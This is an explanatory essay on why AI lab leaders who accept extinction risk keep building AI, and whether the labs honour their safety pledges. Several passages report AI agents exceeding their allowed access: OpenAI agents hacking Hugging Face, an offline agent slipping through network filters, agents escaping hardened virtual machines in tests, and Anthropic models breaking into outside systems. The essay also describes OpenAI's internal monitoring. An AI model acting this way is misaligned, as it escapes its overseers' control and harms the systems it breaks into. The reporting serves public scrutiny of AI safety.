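Even these admissions cover only part of what Anthropic's leaders may believe, because a prospectus is about losses to shareholders. In *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, Chakravorti (2026) complains that the prospectus counts harm to everyone else only where it might become a cost to the company, and he wants Anthropic to publish a second document about the risks to the public. The prospectus does bear directly on the charge of doom marketing, because it warns investors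 that Anthropic's own public statements about AI risk "may be used against us in litigation".

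## Why people who accept the risk build the technology anyway

Joseph Carlsmith, who wrote the 2021 analysis of power-seeking AI, joined Anthropic in November 2025 to help design the character of its model Claude. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy going to Anthropic* (2025), he put the chance that AI will destroy humanity's entire future in double digits. He also wrote that Anthropic itself had a serious chance of causing human extinction or disempowerment, or playing an important part in causing them, and that everyone who works there should face this.

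People who build AI despite accepting the risk usually say that if they didn't, someone less careful would. They also argue that safety research needs the strongest models, that a leading company can influence its rivals, that AI's benefits are worth some risk, and that one person's departure would change little.

### Someone less careful would build it

Carlsmith thinks the only viable justifications for trying to develop superintelligence depend on the possibility that somebody else will develop it anyway. Amodei wrote in September 2026 that not building AI could put it "in the hands of authoritarian powers". According to The Next Web, Jacob Coxon, who quit Anthropic that month, said lab researchers carry on because they think a competitor will move faster if they stop.

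Whether the argument works depends on four quantities:

- r_other is the risk of catastrophe if a less careful developer leads.
- r_careful is the risk if the careful company leads.
- q is the chance that joining the race puts the careful company in the lead.
- d is the risk that joining adds by making the race faster.

If the careful company stays out, the total risk is r_other. If it joins, the total is:

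q × r_careful + (1 − q) × r_other + d

Joining therefore lowers the total risk only if:

q × (r_other − r_careful) > d

Suppose, for illustration, that the more careful company has a 30% chance of leading (q), and that the risk is 20% if a rival leads (r_other) and 10% if the careful company does (r_careful). The chance that the careful company leads then lowers the total risk by 3 percentage points. If the faster race adds 4 points, the total risk rises from 20% to 21%, even though the company is half as risky as its rivals.

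Nobody has measured d, but it could be large, because a new competitor gives every other lab less time to test its models. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #69* also describes a vicious cycle in which looser safety commitments speed up AI development, and the faster race gives companies a reason to loosen their commitments further.

The company's existence can also change how careful its rivals are. Carlsmith feels worse about the AI landscape when he imagines it without Anthropic, but he notes that the comparison has to include what its staff would be doing instead. Some might be making OpenAI or Google DeepMind safer. But rivals might also copy Anthropic's precautions. The table keeps q at 30%, and all its numbers are invented.

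| Illustrative case | Total risk if the company stays out | Total risk if it joins |
|---|---|---|
| The race adds 1 point | 20% | 18% |
| The race adds 4 points | 20% | 21% |
| The race adds 4 points, but rivals copy the company's precautions and their risk falls to 17% | 20% | 18.9% |
| The race adds 1 point, but the company's staff would otherwise have cut its rivals' risk to 17% | 17% | 18% |
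| The race adds 1 point, and the company is no safer than its rivals | 20% | 21% |

Small changes in the assumptions reverse the answer, so a sincere person could use this argument to defend either joining or staying out.

### Every company can reach the same conclusion

Altman and Musk wanted OpenAI to be an alternative to Google. Anthropic's founders later left OpenAI to start their own company, and Musk launched xAI a few months after calling for a pause.

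Each founder could believe that their own company was the least risky, but they can't all have been right. If three companies enter for this reason and all are as risky as the existing developers, there are three more competitors and the leader is no safer. Founders also have a motive to overrate their own caution, because believing in it lets them do exciting work and become rich.

Karpf argues that "nothing about the AI future is inevitable" and that regulation can change what companies find profitable. He also notes that Anthropic was preparing to sell shares and boasting of a $30 trillion market. This financial interest is a good reason to want an estimate of the alternative from somebody who doesn't own shares, though it doesn't show that Amodei's estimate is wrong.

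### Access to the strongest models

Anthropic's founders believed that serious safety research required the most capable models. Carlsmith agrees that companies at the frontier are well placed to do alignment research on those models, publish the results and show people how the models misbehave. Amodei calls current models "an almost endless gold mine of insight" into how to build AI well and what can go wrong.

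The argument has become stronger as models have improved. Nobody could have learned much about how hundreds of agents cooperate in a cyberattack by studying the chatbots of 2022.

But researchers who need access to a powerful model don't have to own a company that races to build one. Amodei's own plan would give outside evaluators access much like an employee's. They still couldn't order an expensive training run to test an idea, so a lab would have an advantage. That advantage is a much stronger reason to have a lab near the frontier than to push the frontier forward.

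### Influence over rivals and rules

Amodei thinks a careful company can start a "Race to the Top", partly through recruitment. In his November 2026 essay, he says that when a candidate joins Anthropic because of some responsible practice, he asks them to give that reason to the companies they turned down. After a few candidates have done so, he says, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. Customers and the media can have a similar effect.

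If he is right, Anthropic can reduce the risk even when another company leads, as in the table's third case. But his account of how this works comes from his own experience, and his rivals might describe their reasons differently. In September Anthropic committed to admitting embedded evaluators, and later that month AI companies advocated similar steps in the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments. Anthropic's example may have influenced them, but the Hugging Face hack may have too.

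Amodei admits there is "a real tension" in the strategy. A leading company has more influence over the others, but being ahead also speeds up the whole field. In the inequality, whatever raises q tends to raise d too.

Carlsmith thinks Anthropic is probably good for the world on balance, partly because it can set an example and support sensible regulation. But he is wary of any argument that relies on the company doing these things when they would seriously damage its business.

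### Benefits that justify some risk

Amodei believes AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. He has personal reasons to care, since his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, and he himself survived an early cancer that doctors could not have treated fifty years ago.

Carlsmith replies that these benefits don't currently justify the risk of building superintelligence. He thinks even a selfish person would probably gain from waiting at least a few years while safety research improved.

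A rough calculation supports him. About 60 million of the world's roughly eight billion people die each year. If superintelligence prevented every death from the day it arrived, which is a very generous assumption, a year's delay would lead to 60 million more deaths. Counting only people alive today, the delay would still be worthwhile if it lowered the chance of extinction by more than 0.75 percentage points. Amodei thinks an extra year or two could "greatly reduce" the risk of something going seriously wrong, which suggests a larger benefit than that.

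The benefits are therefore a good reason to build advanced AI eventually. Carlsmith agrees, because he thinks humanity will need advanced AI or something equivalent to achieve anything near its full potential. But the benefits are a poor reason to build it as fast as possible, and Amodei no longer argues for doing so.

### What one employee can change

An employee can ask the narrower question of whether the world is better off with them at the company. Carlsmith starts by assuming that a worker strengthens whatever the employer is already doing, so someone at a harmful company should expect to do harm. But he thinks a person's own work can outweigh this, and cites Evan Hubinger and Ethan Perez, who work on safety at Anthropic, as people who seem right to be there.

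A more common version is that quitting is pointless because the company would hire someone else. If that is true, staying also achieves little. The argument is stronger for a safety researcher whose replacement would be less worried or less skilled. It is weaker for an engineer who makes models more capable, because speeding up development even slightly adds to the danger.

Carlsmith also warns against a bad version of the argument, in which people say that they want to be "part of the action" and that others will build AI regardless. Money can distort people's reasoning too. One reader objected that nobody evaluating Claude's principles should stand to lose a fortune by concluding that further training was unsafe. Carlsmith replied that the conflict of interest was real, but he planned to accept shares for now. His reasons included donating to good causes, being financially secure and helping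 his family. He said he might give up the shares later, and that if joining turned out to be a mistake, he hoped to admit it and leave.

### The race as a prisoner's dilemma

Axios describes the race as a prisoner's dilemma. Everyone may be safer if all the labs slow down, but a lab or country that slows down alone risks losing. In a true prisoner's dilemma, whatever one side does, the other does better by rushing, so both rush even though both would prefer that neither did.

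In *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, Carlsmith argues that the situation may be more hopeful. He imagines two countries that could build superintelligence, with a 50% chance of extinction if your country rushes and gets there first, 60% if the other does, and 10% if neither rushes.

Choosing between these outcomes also requires a view of the worlds in which people survive. Suppose you value a world led by your country at 100, one led by your rival at 50, a shared one at 75 and extinction at 0. Suppose too that if both countries rush, each is equally likely to win. The expected values for your country, using Carlsmith's probabilities and these invented values, are:

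| | Rival goes slow | Rival rushes |
|---|---|---|
| You go slow | 67.5 | 20 |
| You rush | 50 | 35 |

A country does best to match its rival's pace, whether fast or slow. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after hunters who can catch a stag only together and will each chase a hare if they expect the others to leave. If both countries reason this way and trust each other, they can both go slow, and neither gains by speeding up.

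Now suppose you think a world led by your rival is as bad as extinction, and you value a shared world at 50. If the rival goes slow, going slow is worth 45 and rushing is still worth 50. If the rival rushes, going slow is worth nothing and rushing is worth 25. Rushing is now better whatever the rival does, so this is a prisoner's dilemma.

The fear that a rival will win can therefore create the dilemma even when both sides agree that AI is dangerous. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent came close to this view when he said that if China pulled ahead on AI, "then nothing else matters", Axios reported. Alex Zhao, a research scientist at OpenAI, compared the race to the Manhattan Project and warned that fear of falling behind could make governments tolerate catastrophic risks.

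Neither game describes a competitor who doesn't believe in the danger. That competitor would rush anyway and see no point in an agreement. Carlsmith uses this to answer the argument that Anthropic should stop because it would want everyone in its position to stop. He points out that some developers would not follow Anthropic's example, whatever its reasons for stopping.

### What a verified agreement would change

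In a prisoner's dilemma, a promise to go slow is not enough, because each side gains by breaking it. Inspectors can change this if they catch cheating early enough for the other side to start rushing too. In the example, a cheat would then get 25 instead of 50, less than the 45 from keeping the agreement. Inspectors have an easier job in a stag hunt, where each side wants to go slow as long as it knows the other will.

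An agreement would also weaken the main reason for joining the race. If inspectors can stop a reckless developer from building superintelligence, a careful company no longer has to build it first.

Amodei considers embedded evaluators the key to verifying any promise to slow down, and compares them to the supervisors regulators sometimes place inside banks. Carlsmith is more hopeful about regulation within one country than about international limits, though he is fairly pessimistic about both. He would make it illegal for a company to proceed until a neutral third party had certified its safety, with evidence at least as detailed as regulators require for nuclear power or commercial flight.

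Agreements between countries are harder because no world government can enforce them. Carlsmith points to treaties on chemical weapons and international nuclear inspections as precedents. Frontier AI also depends on large numbers of chips from a very specific supply chain, which gives governments something to control. But a body strong enough to enforce a worldwide limit might acquire dangerous power, and a crude ban could stop the alignment research it was meant to allow time for.

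Without an agreement, a company that is four months ahead can still spend those months on safety and not fall behind. Carlsmith calls this "burning a lead". A company can also drop out of the race and put more of its resources into safety research, but the other developers would continue.

In an interview that a reader quoted under Carlsmith's post, Holden Karnofsky of Anthropic said he would not want to help build an AI system at all if it could cause unlimited harm and showed concrete signs of wanting to. If its intentions were unclear, his decision would depend on whether a pause would persuade governments and rivals to act or only make them laugh. Carlsmith thinks Anthropic may someday have to drop out whatever its rivals do, and wishes he were more confident that it would.

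### The case for stopping

*Let's think about slowing down AI* (Grace, 2022) argues that people who fear a machine that could destroy the world should at least consider preventing anyone from building it, instead of trying to build a safe one first. Cal Newport goes further, saying companies that believe their own warnings should stop. Coxon left the AI industry and said private companies should not be making this decision alone. Carlsmith agrees that no private company should be able to impose such a risk on everyone, but he doesn't think it follows that Anthropic should shut down on its own.

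The most prominent attack on Anthropic's position appeared on 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading. *The MisAnthropic Statement* (2026) accuses the company of warning that self-improving AI could escape human control while it "races to build it first". It says Anthropic uses its reputation for safety to attract investors and staff, and concludes that the company "is not a safe AI company". According to *AISN #86* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026), the Center for AI Safety led the effort, and more than 1,000 people signed the statement within a week.

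Constantin (2026), in *‘Not a safe AI company’*, set out the center's three charges against Anthropic: that it presents recursive self-improvement to investors as an advantage, dropped its commitment to pause unilaterally, and lobbied to weaken safety bills. A month earlier, a leaked bill from Anthropic had angered safety advocates, who said it would make a dangerous model harder to stop. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, reported that the company would revise the bill.

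The signatories include Nate Soares, who thinks superintelligence would kill everyone; Gary Marcus, who thinks it wouldn't; and Guillaume Verdon, who founded a movement to build AI as fast as possible. They can agree that Anthropic's conduct contradicts its warnings without agreeing that the warnings are true. Some of them, including Verdon and xAI co-founder Igor Babuschkin, run their own AI companies. Such a varied list of signatories is therefore better evidence of distrust in Anthropic than of how dangerous its work is.

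The statement doesn't include an estimate of what would happen if Anthropic stopped, so it doesn't show whether the inequality holds. It does give a reason to doubt one term, r_careful. Dan Hendrycks, who runs the Center for AI Safety, warned of "a company that convinces itself its own dominance is the greater good". If Anthropic's leaders have fooled themselves in this way, their estimate of r_careful is probably too low.

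Amodei answers this kind of criticism for Anthropic in his November essay. He denies that the Race to the Top means rushing to build safe AI before others can build unsafe AI. He admits to "many mistakes" but says Anthropic has repeatedly given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission. He also proposes laws that would set speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, which would restrict Anthropic too.

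Amodei's central claim is that Anthropic can make the total risk lower than it would be without the company. That is the right comparison, but he doesn't estimate how much Anthropic has sped up the race, so readers can't tell whether the claim is true.

### Whether building AI is evidence of disbelief

Coxon and Hubinger worked at the same company, and both believed that AI could kill everyone. They disagreed about what to do, and Coxon resigned while Hubinger stayed. An outsider could not have worked out what either believed from that choice alone.

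The same is true of founders. Someone who puts the risk at 20% if other developers build AI has a reason to start a company, provided they think they can halve that risk without speeding up the race too much. Founders who think there is no risk can start one simply because AI is interesting and profitable.

Building AI is still some evidence that a person doesn't accept the risk, because accepting it deters at least a few people. Suppose 100 people who accept the risk argument and 100 who reject it are each offered a frontier lab to run. If 50 of the believers and 90 of the skeptics say yes, 36% of the people running labs will be believers, compared with half of those who received the offer. This evidence weakens as more believers are persuaded to join. It does not outweigh the statements of people like Legg and Amodei, who described AI's dangers long before they could profit from doing so.

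How a company behaves once it is in the race is more informative. A leader who only wants to win will care about q, the chance of getting ahead, but one who believes the argument should also try to keep d small, support inspections that could make the company lose its lead, and let outsiders check whether the company is safer than its rivals.

Such a leader should also be willing to stop sooner than Amodei has promised to. He says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that building AI safely was impossible. But even if safe AI is possible, Anthropic could be making a catastrophe more likely by competing, in which case, by his own argument, it should stop.

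## Whether the companies act on what they say

A lab whose leaders believe the risk argument should keep its safety promises when they become inconvenient, hold back products it could sell, pay for safety work, and support rules that would bind it as well as its rivals. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have each done some of this. But by mid-2026, all three and Meta had also weakened their promises to stop if their models became too dangerous.

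### How a safety framework works

Those promises were part of the companies' safety frameworks, the published policies that set out which dangerous capabilities they test for and what they will do if a model has them. Anthropic published the first one in September 2023. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund for the research centre GovAI, counts 11 other companies that have since adopted something similar.

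A typical framework has four steps:

1. The company sets a threshold for a dangerous capability, such as being able to help someone make a biological weapon.
2. It tests new models to see whether they have reached the threshold.
3. If a model has, the company adds stronger safeguards, such as filters that block dangerous answers and better protection against theft of the model's weights.
4. If the safeguards aren't ready, the company holds the model back or stops training it.

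Without the promise to stop, the company can continue regardless of the test results. The tests themselves are also inconclusive. Anthropic (2026) admits that its models now pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it can no longer use those tests to argue that the risk is low. But passing them doesn't prove that a model could help someone build a weapon. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to find out, but the results were ambiguous, and such studies take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they end.

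The company that sets the thresholds usually also runs the tests and decides what the results mean. OpenAI's leaders can overrule its Safety Advisory Group, an internal review body, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026). The institute could not tell whether anyone at Google DeepMind can halt a release independently of the executives.

### Promises to governments

In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Microsoft, made voluntary commitments to the White House. They promised to have both staff and outsiders test their models before release, to protect the model weights, and to publish what the models could and couldn't do. Nine more companies joined later.

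In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), Jennifer Wang and colleagues compared the public records of all 16 companies with their promises to the White House. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, but the average was a little over half. On protecting model weights, the average was 17%, and 11 companies scored zero. A company could guard its weights well without publishing how, so the low scores are better evidence that companies disclose little than that their security is poor.

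At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies agreed to publish safety frameworks by February 2025. They also agreed "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they couldn't keep its risks below the thresholds they had set. Z.ai and the French company Mistral signed. By June 2026 Z.ai still had no published framework, and the Future of Life Institute was still urging Mistral to publish a full one. xAI has a framework, but the institute found no procedure connecting a breach of the framework's thresholds to a decision about release.

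Google has a framework too, but it was slow to publish its test results for Gemini 2.5 Pro. It released the model in March 2025 and published the first safety document about three weeks later. Google explained that the release was experimental, though the public could already use the model.

Companies have backed away most from their promise not to build or release dangerous models. In April 2025 OpenAI said it might "adjust" its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, but that it would still keep its own safeguards at "a level more protective", as *OpenAI says it may adjust its safety requirements* (2025) reported. By July 2026 the Future of Life Institute had concluded that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or voided pledges to pause unilaterally, in some cases by making the pledge depend on what competitors did. Axios'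 *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) took this to mean that the voluntary system was eroding before governments had replaced it with anything durable.

Stuart Russell, who helped grade the companies for the institute, said they were now planning to release new systems "even if it's demonstrably unsafe to do so". The revised policies allow this in some circumstances, but that doesn't mean the companies plan to do it.

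### Anthropic drops its promise to pause

Anthropic made the most closely watched of these changes on 24 February 2026, with version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy. It had previously described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless safeguards kept the risk acceptable. Version 3.0 drops that language and separates what Anthropic will do regardless of its rivals from what it recommends for the whole industry. Security strong enough to stop a foreign state's hackers from stealing a model is now only a recommendation.

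Anthropic gave several reasons:

- **Competition.** An executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*.
- **Ambiguous tests.** Anthropic had hoped that a model crossing a threshold would persuade governments and rivals to act, but its uncertainty about the results made for a weak case.
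- **Politics.** Governments had moved slowly and now cared more about competitiveness and growth.
- **Feasibility.** A report by the research organisation RAND called the highest level of security "currently not possible", and thought it would probably require help from the national security community.

Another reason, Williams and Freund report, is that the old policy gave Anthropic an incentive to misjudge its own models. Declaring that a model had crossed a threshold could force the company to pay for very expensive safeguards or to pause.

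The old promise was also weaker than it looked. The 2023 version let Anthropic loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer being about to cause a global catastrophe. From the second version on, Anthropic could also loosen them if a rival had passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards. This exception was in a footnote, and many people thought the promise was binding. Williams and Freund say Anthropic failed to correct them. Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow the company closely believe it broke its commitments.

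Anthropic kept its existing safeguards and must now publish a Risk Report every three to six months explaining why it went ahead with its models, including those that only staff use if they pose significant extra risk. It also publishes a list of nonbinding safety goals. Williams and Freund disliked the new policy at first but came to prefer it to a promise that Anthropic would not have kept. They remain concerned that the company mostly assesses itself, since outsiders have to review a report only if it covers a very capable model and Anthropic has cut a lot from the public version.

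Their preference for honesty is reasonable, but the timing of one change is awkward. Under the old policy, once a model could fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher at Anthropic, the company had to argue in writing that the risks were acceptable. The new threshold is much higher, and a model meets it only if it could compress two years of AI progress into one. Six months later, AI was doing about a quarter of Anthropic's research and development with only broad human oversight. The company may therefore have dropped the earlier requirement shortly before it would have applied. Anthropic had revised the policy three more times by 26 May, according to the list of versions on its website.

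### OpenAI's 20% pledge

In July 2023 OpenAI set up a team called Superalignment, led by Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, to work out within four years how to control superintelligence. The company promised the project 20% of the computing power it had "secured to date".

The team never got the computing power it was promised, according to the sources Kahn (2024) spoke to for *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*. Quartz reported that OpenAI's leaders repeatedly refused the team's requests for chips. OpenAI disbanded the team in May 2024, when Sutskever and Leike resigned, and said it was integrating the work into its other research. A later New Yorker investigation put the team's real share at 1–2% of OpenAI's computing power, according to daily.dev's summary, *Sam Altman promised billions for AI safety. Here’s what OpenAI actually spent*.

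That last figure is less damning than it looks because the pledge was for a fixed amount. Suppose OpenAI had secured 100 units of computing power by July 2023. The pledge would then be worth 20 units over four years, or 5 a year. If OpenAI used an average of 400 units a year over that period, 5 units would be 1.25% of the total. Many people took the pledge to mean 20% of all OpenAI's computing power, and OpenAI did little to correct them.

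The refused requests and the decision to disband a four-year project after ten months are harder to excuse. In August 2024 Altman said OpenAI was committed to giving at least 20% of its computing resources to safety efforts across the company. This may be a larger amount, but "safety efforts" is so broad that nobody outside OpenAI could check whether the company had kept its word.

### OpenAI's two pauses

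OpenAI's later conduct was more impressive. After its agents hacked Hugging Face in July 2026, it stopped its frontier models from doing research in which they could run code or use tools with internet access, then let jobs resume one at a time. On 7 August it decided that its upcoming model, Astra, might have reached "Critical", the highest level of hacking ability in its safety framework. OpenAI had pledged to pause development at that level until it could build better controls, as Nolan reported.

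According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company then paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models meant for release, and put its largest planned training run on hold until it had more evidence of alignment. Some work on Astra continued in places that met the new security standard. OpenAI therefore kept its pledge only in part.

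It also expanded its monitoring. Detectors inspect a model's internal activity at every token and pass anything suspicious to more powerful automated investigators. If the investigators find a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff must pause the work unless they can show within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm, as Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) also reported.

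OpenAI wrote that the new security measures brought "great cost and delays" to its research, but gave no total. It estimated that monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as running the monitored models. OpenAI could otherwise use that computing power to serve customers or run experiments.

But OpenAI released Astra in September, after only a short delay. *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that the company was also rewriting its safety framework. It could therefore change the rules for Critical models soon after they first seemed to apply.

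The second pause began when an agent that was supposed to be offline got through a gap in OpenAI's network filters on 20 September and reached a public chatbot. OpenAI's monitors raised the alarm within 15 minutes. The company stopped the agent's training run, then paused all other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models, according to IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026). It abandoned that run. The company lost research time, but it lost no sales because ChatGPT and the models it sells to other businesses were unaffected.

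OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* says the pause ended on 1 October. KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access* reported that the company had barred internet access during frontier training. OpenAI also had its strongest models attack the new defenses. Its *Securing our frontier model training environment* describes how, in these tests, agents escaped from hardened virtual machines and found new paths to the internet.

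OpenAI's decision to hold back its largest training run is better evidence that it believes in the danger than its tighter security is. Any company would have tightened security after its product broke into another business, whether or not it worried about extinction. OpenAI held back the run to wait for evidence about the model's behaviour as well as for better security.

In August Anthropic, by contrast, said that its guardrails prevented the kind of misbehaviour that might require such a pause, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). That was a bold claim, since it had disclosed weeks earlier that its own models had broken into outside systems during tests. By late September Anthropic had paused non-essential training and frozen parts of its reinforcement learning set-up, according to *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026) in the Chinese newspaper 北京商报.

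### Claude Mythos Preview

In its best-known act of restraint, Anthropic decided in April 2026 not to put Claude Mythos Preview on general sale because the model was so good at hacking. Through a programme called Project Glasswing, it gave selected organisations access so that they could find and fix flaws in their software. Anthropic had a sound reason for caution. In June the research group Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence and found a real jump in the model's ability to exploit flaws, about seven months ahead of the trend, though it was less sure of the practical gain in finding them.

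On 9 June Anthropic began selling Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, with safeguards that passed some requests to a weaker model. The restriction therefore cost Anthropic about two months of general sales of its best model. The loss is hard to estimate because some of the selected organisations were valuable customers, and the publicity may have brought in others. A company short of chips might have had to limit access to a large new model anyway.

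The restriction is good evidence that Anthropic's leaders will delay a product they consider dangerous, but weak evidence that they believe the risk argument. It protected the public more from criminals than from AI escaping control.

The US government forced some of the restricted releases in 2026. Nolan reported that US officials made OpenAI delay the full release of GPT-5.6 and split it into restricted tiers, after similar action against Anthropic's models. Those delays are not evidence of whether the labs would have waited voluntarily.

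### What the labs spend on safety

No frontier lab publishes a complete safety budget that outsiders can check. The available figures come from different years and measure different things:

| What someone counted | Date | Figure |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI staff working on the safety of AGI | August 2024 | About 16, down from about 30 |
| Safety papers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI | January 2022 to July 2024 | 80 |
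| xAI's safety team | June 2026 | No evidence of a meaningful one |
| OpenAI's computing power for monitoring | August 2026 | About 20% of what the monitored models use |
| Anthropic engineers moved to safety and reliability work | September 2026 | About 150 |

The first figure is an estimate that Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left OpenAI in April 2024, gave in an interview with Fortune (2024). Those who had left included John Schulman, one of the company's founders, and Collin Burns and Jeffrey Wu, who had worked on alignment. The count of papers comes from Oscar Delaney and colleagues' *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (2024). It excludes work the labs did not publish, and it counts a short paper the same as a major one.

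The Future of Life Institute reported on xAI, and the figure for Anthropic comes from the Chinese newspaper. If it is correct, Anthropic moved 150 people, nearly 3% of those who listed it as their employer on LinkedIn that summer. But the newspaper used the word 安全, which means both "safety" and "security", so some of them may have been protecting servers from hackers.

The same problem exists in English. Training a chatbot to follow instructions is alignment work, but it also makes the chatbot a better product. A lab that spends $100 million on it could count all or none of that as safety spending. OpenAI monitors for agents that have gone out of control, but the same system can stop an agent from deleting a customer's files.

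### When better models look like safer ones

In *Safetywashing* (2024), Richard Ren, Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, and colleagues found a similar problem with the tests researchers use to measure safety. They asked whether models do better on these tests because developers have made them safer or simply because the models are more capable.

They first gave dozens of language models a set of ordinary tests in subjects such as mathematics, reasoning and general knowledge. A model that did well on one usually did well on the others, so they could combine the results into a single capability score that captured about three-quarters of the differences between models. Then they calculated how closely each safety test tracked that score:

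capabilities correlation = correlation across models (safety test score, capability score)

A correlation near 1 means that more capable models almost always look safer on the test. Many popular tests had high correlations, including one of moral judgement and one of whether models repeat common misconceptions. Tests of social bias were much less correlated with capability. On a test for hazardous knowledge, more capable models looked less safe because they knew more about dangerous subjects.

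If a lab doubles the size of a model and the model's score on an ethics exam rises, the lab can announce that it has made AI safer, though it may only have built a larger model. Ren and colleagues call this safetywashing. The model might really be better at moral questions, but the improvement would have come without any safety research. A lab that wants to show commitment to safety should therefore report progress on problems that don't go away as models become more capable.

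### State laws and campaign money

California's SB 1047 would have required developers of the most expensive models to adopt safety plans and be able to shut their models down. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed the bill in 2024, and OpenAI argued that the federal government should handle the risks from such models. Anthropic asked for changes, got some of them, and then told the governor, Gavin Newsom, that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. Elon Musk also said California should probably pass it, but Newsom vetoed it.

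A year later Newsom signed SB 53, a lighter law that requires large developers to publish safety frameworks, report serious incidents and protect whistleblowers. Anthropic endorsed the bill before it passed. OpenAI did not endorse it and asked California to accept compliance with federal or European rules instead. New York's governor signed a similar law, the RAISE Act, in December 2025. OpenAI and Anthropic welcomed it while calling for a national standard.

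These laws make some evidence harder to interpret. For example, OpenAI wrote its *Frontier Governance Framework* to comply with California and EU law. Once the law requires a company to publish such a document, publishing it no longer shows that the company cares about safety.

Campaign money shows priorities more clearly. The political group Leading the Future started in August 2025 with more than $100 million from backers including the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. It opposes a patchwork of state AI laws. Its first target was Alex Bores, the New York legislator who sponsored the RAISE Act and was running for Congress. Meta had committed $65 million to its own political groups by February 2026. That month Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, which supports candidates who want stronger AI rules.

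Brockman gave the money personally, but his donation is hard to reconcile with his later call for shared limits on how capable AI may become. A person who fears AI can honestly prefer one national law to fifty different state laws, but Congress had not passed a national law, so defeating state laws would have left labs with fewer rules. Anthropic's donation fits its warnings better, though the leaked bill that angered safety advocates counts against it.

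On 3 September 2026 the sponsors of the New York, California and Illinois laws asked the labs to agree immediately on a way of pacing development that outsiders could verify. They wrote in *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (Bores, Gounardes and colleagues, 2026) that AI would probably advance faster than governments could act. In October, in *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, OpenAI supported collective pacing and government testing of models before release, and promised that concrete proposals on pacing would follow soon. This was a large change from 2025, when Altman opposed requiring government approval.

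### The White House accord and the California lawsuit

On 29 September 2026 AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. The law firm Arnold & Porter explained that "Super Intelligence" is the administration's name for all AI, not only for machines that surpass people. Reuters reported on 3 December that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns xAI, had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due a month later.

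These are modest steps for Anthropic and OpenAI. On 16 November, OpenAI had announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that four outside groups (Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce) would assess the company from inside, with rules on conflicts of interest and publication. In September, it had also said in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that labs should have to document their safety evidence before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run.

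SpaceX has to do more to meet the accord, given the Future of Life Institute's verdict on xAI. Nvidia also signed, though its chief executive denies the danger, so a signature is not evidence that a company's leaders accept the risk argument. The auditors' access and freedom to publish will matter more, and an auditor hired by a company may be reluctant to criticise it.

California is relying on the courts as well as voluntary promises. The Los Angeles Times reported that the state sued OpenAI on 16 November, alleging that the Hugging Face hack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards. If the state proves this, it will have shown that OpenAI took too little care before the hack, whatever the company did afterwards.

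### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index compares companies on many of these points at once. For the July 2026 edition, it collected evidence on 37 indicators in six areas, from public documents and a survey of the companies. Seven experts graded each company in each area against an absolute standard, and the institute averaged their grades. The results, from the institute's two-page summary of the *AI Safety Index* (2026), were:

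| Company | Overall grade, winter 2025 | Overall grade, July 2026 | Score (A = 4) | Safety framework | Existential safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ | 2.66 | B− | D+ |
| OpenAI | C+ | C | 2.28 | C+ | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | C | 2.01 | C | D |
| Meta | D | D+ | 1.32 | C− | F |
| Z.ai | D | D− | 0.88 | D− | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | D− | D− | 0.87 | D− | F |
| xAI | D | F | 0.65 | D | F |
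| DeepSeek | D | F | 0.47 | F | F |
| Mistral | Not graded | F | 0.33 | F | F |

The industry was weakest in "existential safety", which covers a company's preparations for keeping very advanced AI under control. The experts praised some efforts but judged them "entirely inadequate". They also doubted that interpretability research and reading a model's chain of thought would be enough, because detecting a problem does not prevent it.

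The institute campaigns for limits on AI, so it is not a neutral judge. It organised the 2023 pause letter and the 2025 call to prohibit superintelligence. In early 2026 it began a multimillion-dollar campaign for AI regulation, according to its news page, *AI company safety practices fall short of public commitments*. Several of the graders are also campaigners. David Krueger initiated the 2023 extinction statement, and Sneha Revanur runs Encode, which helped organise the *Pacing the Frontier* statement. People with these views would probably grade harshly, so a skeptic could reasonably ignore the F grades for existential safety.

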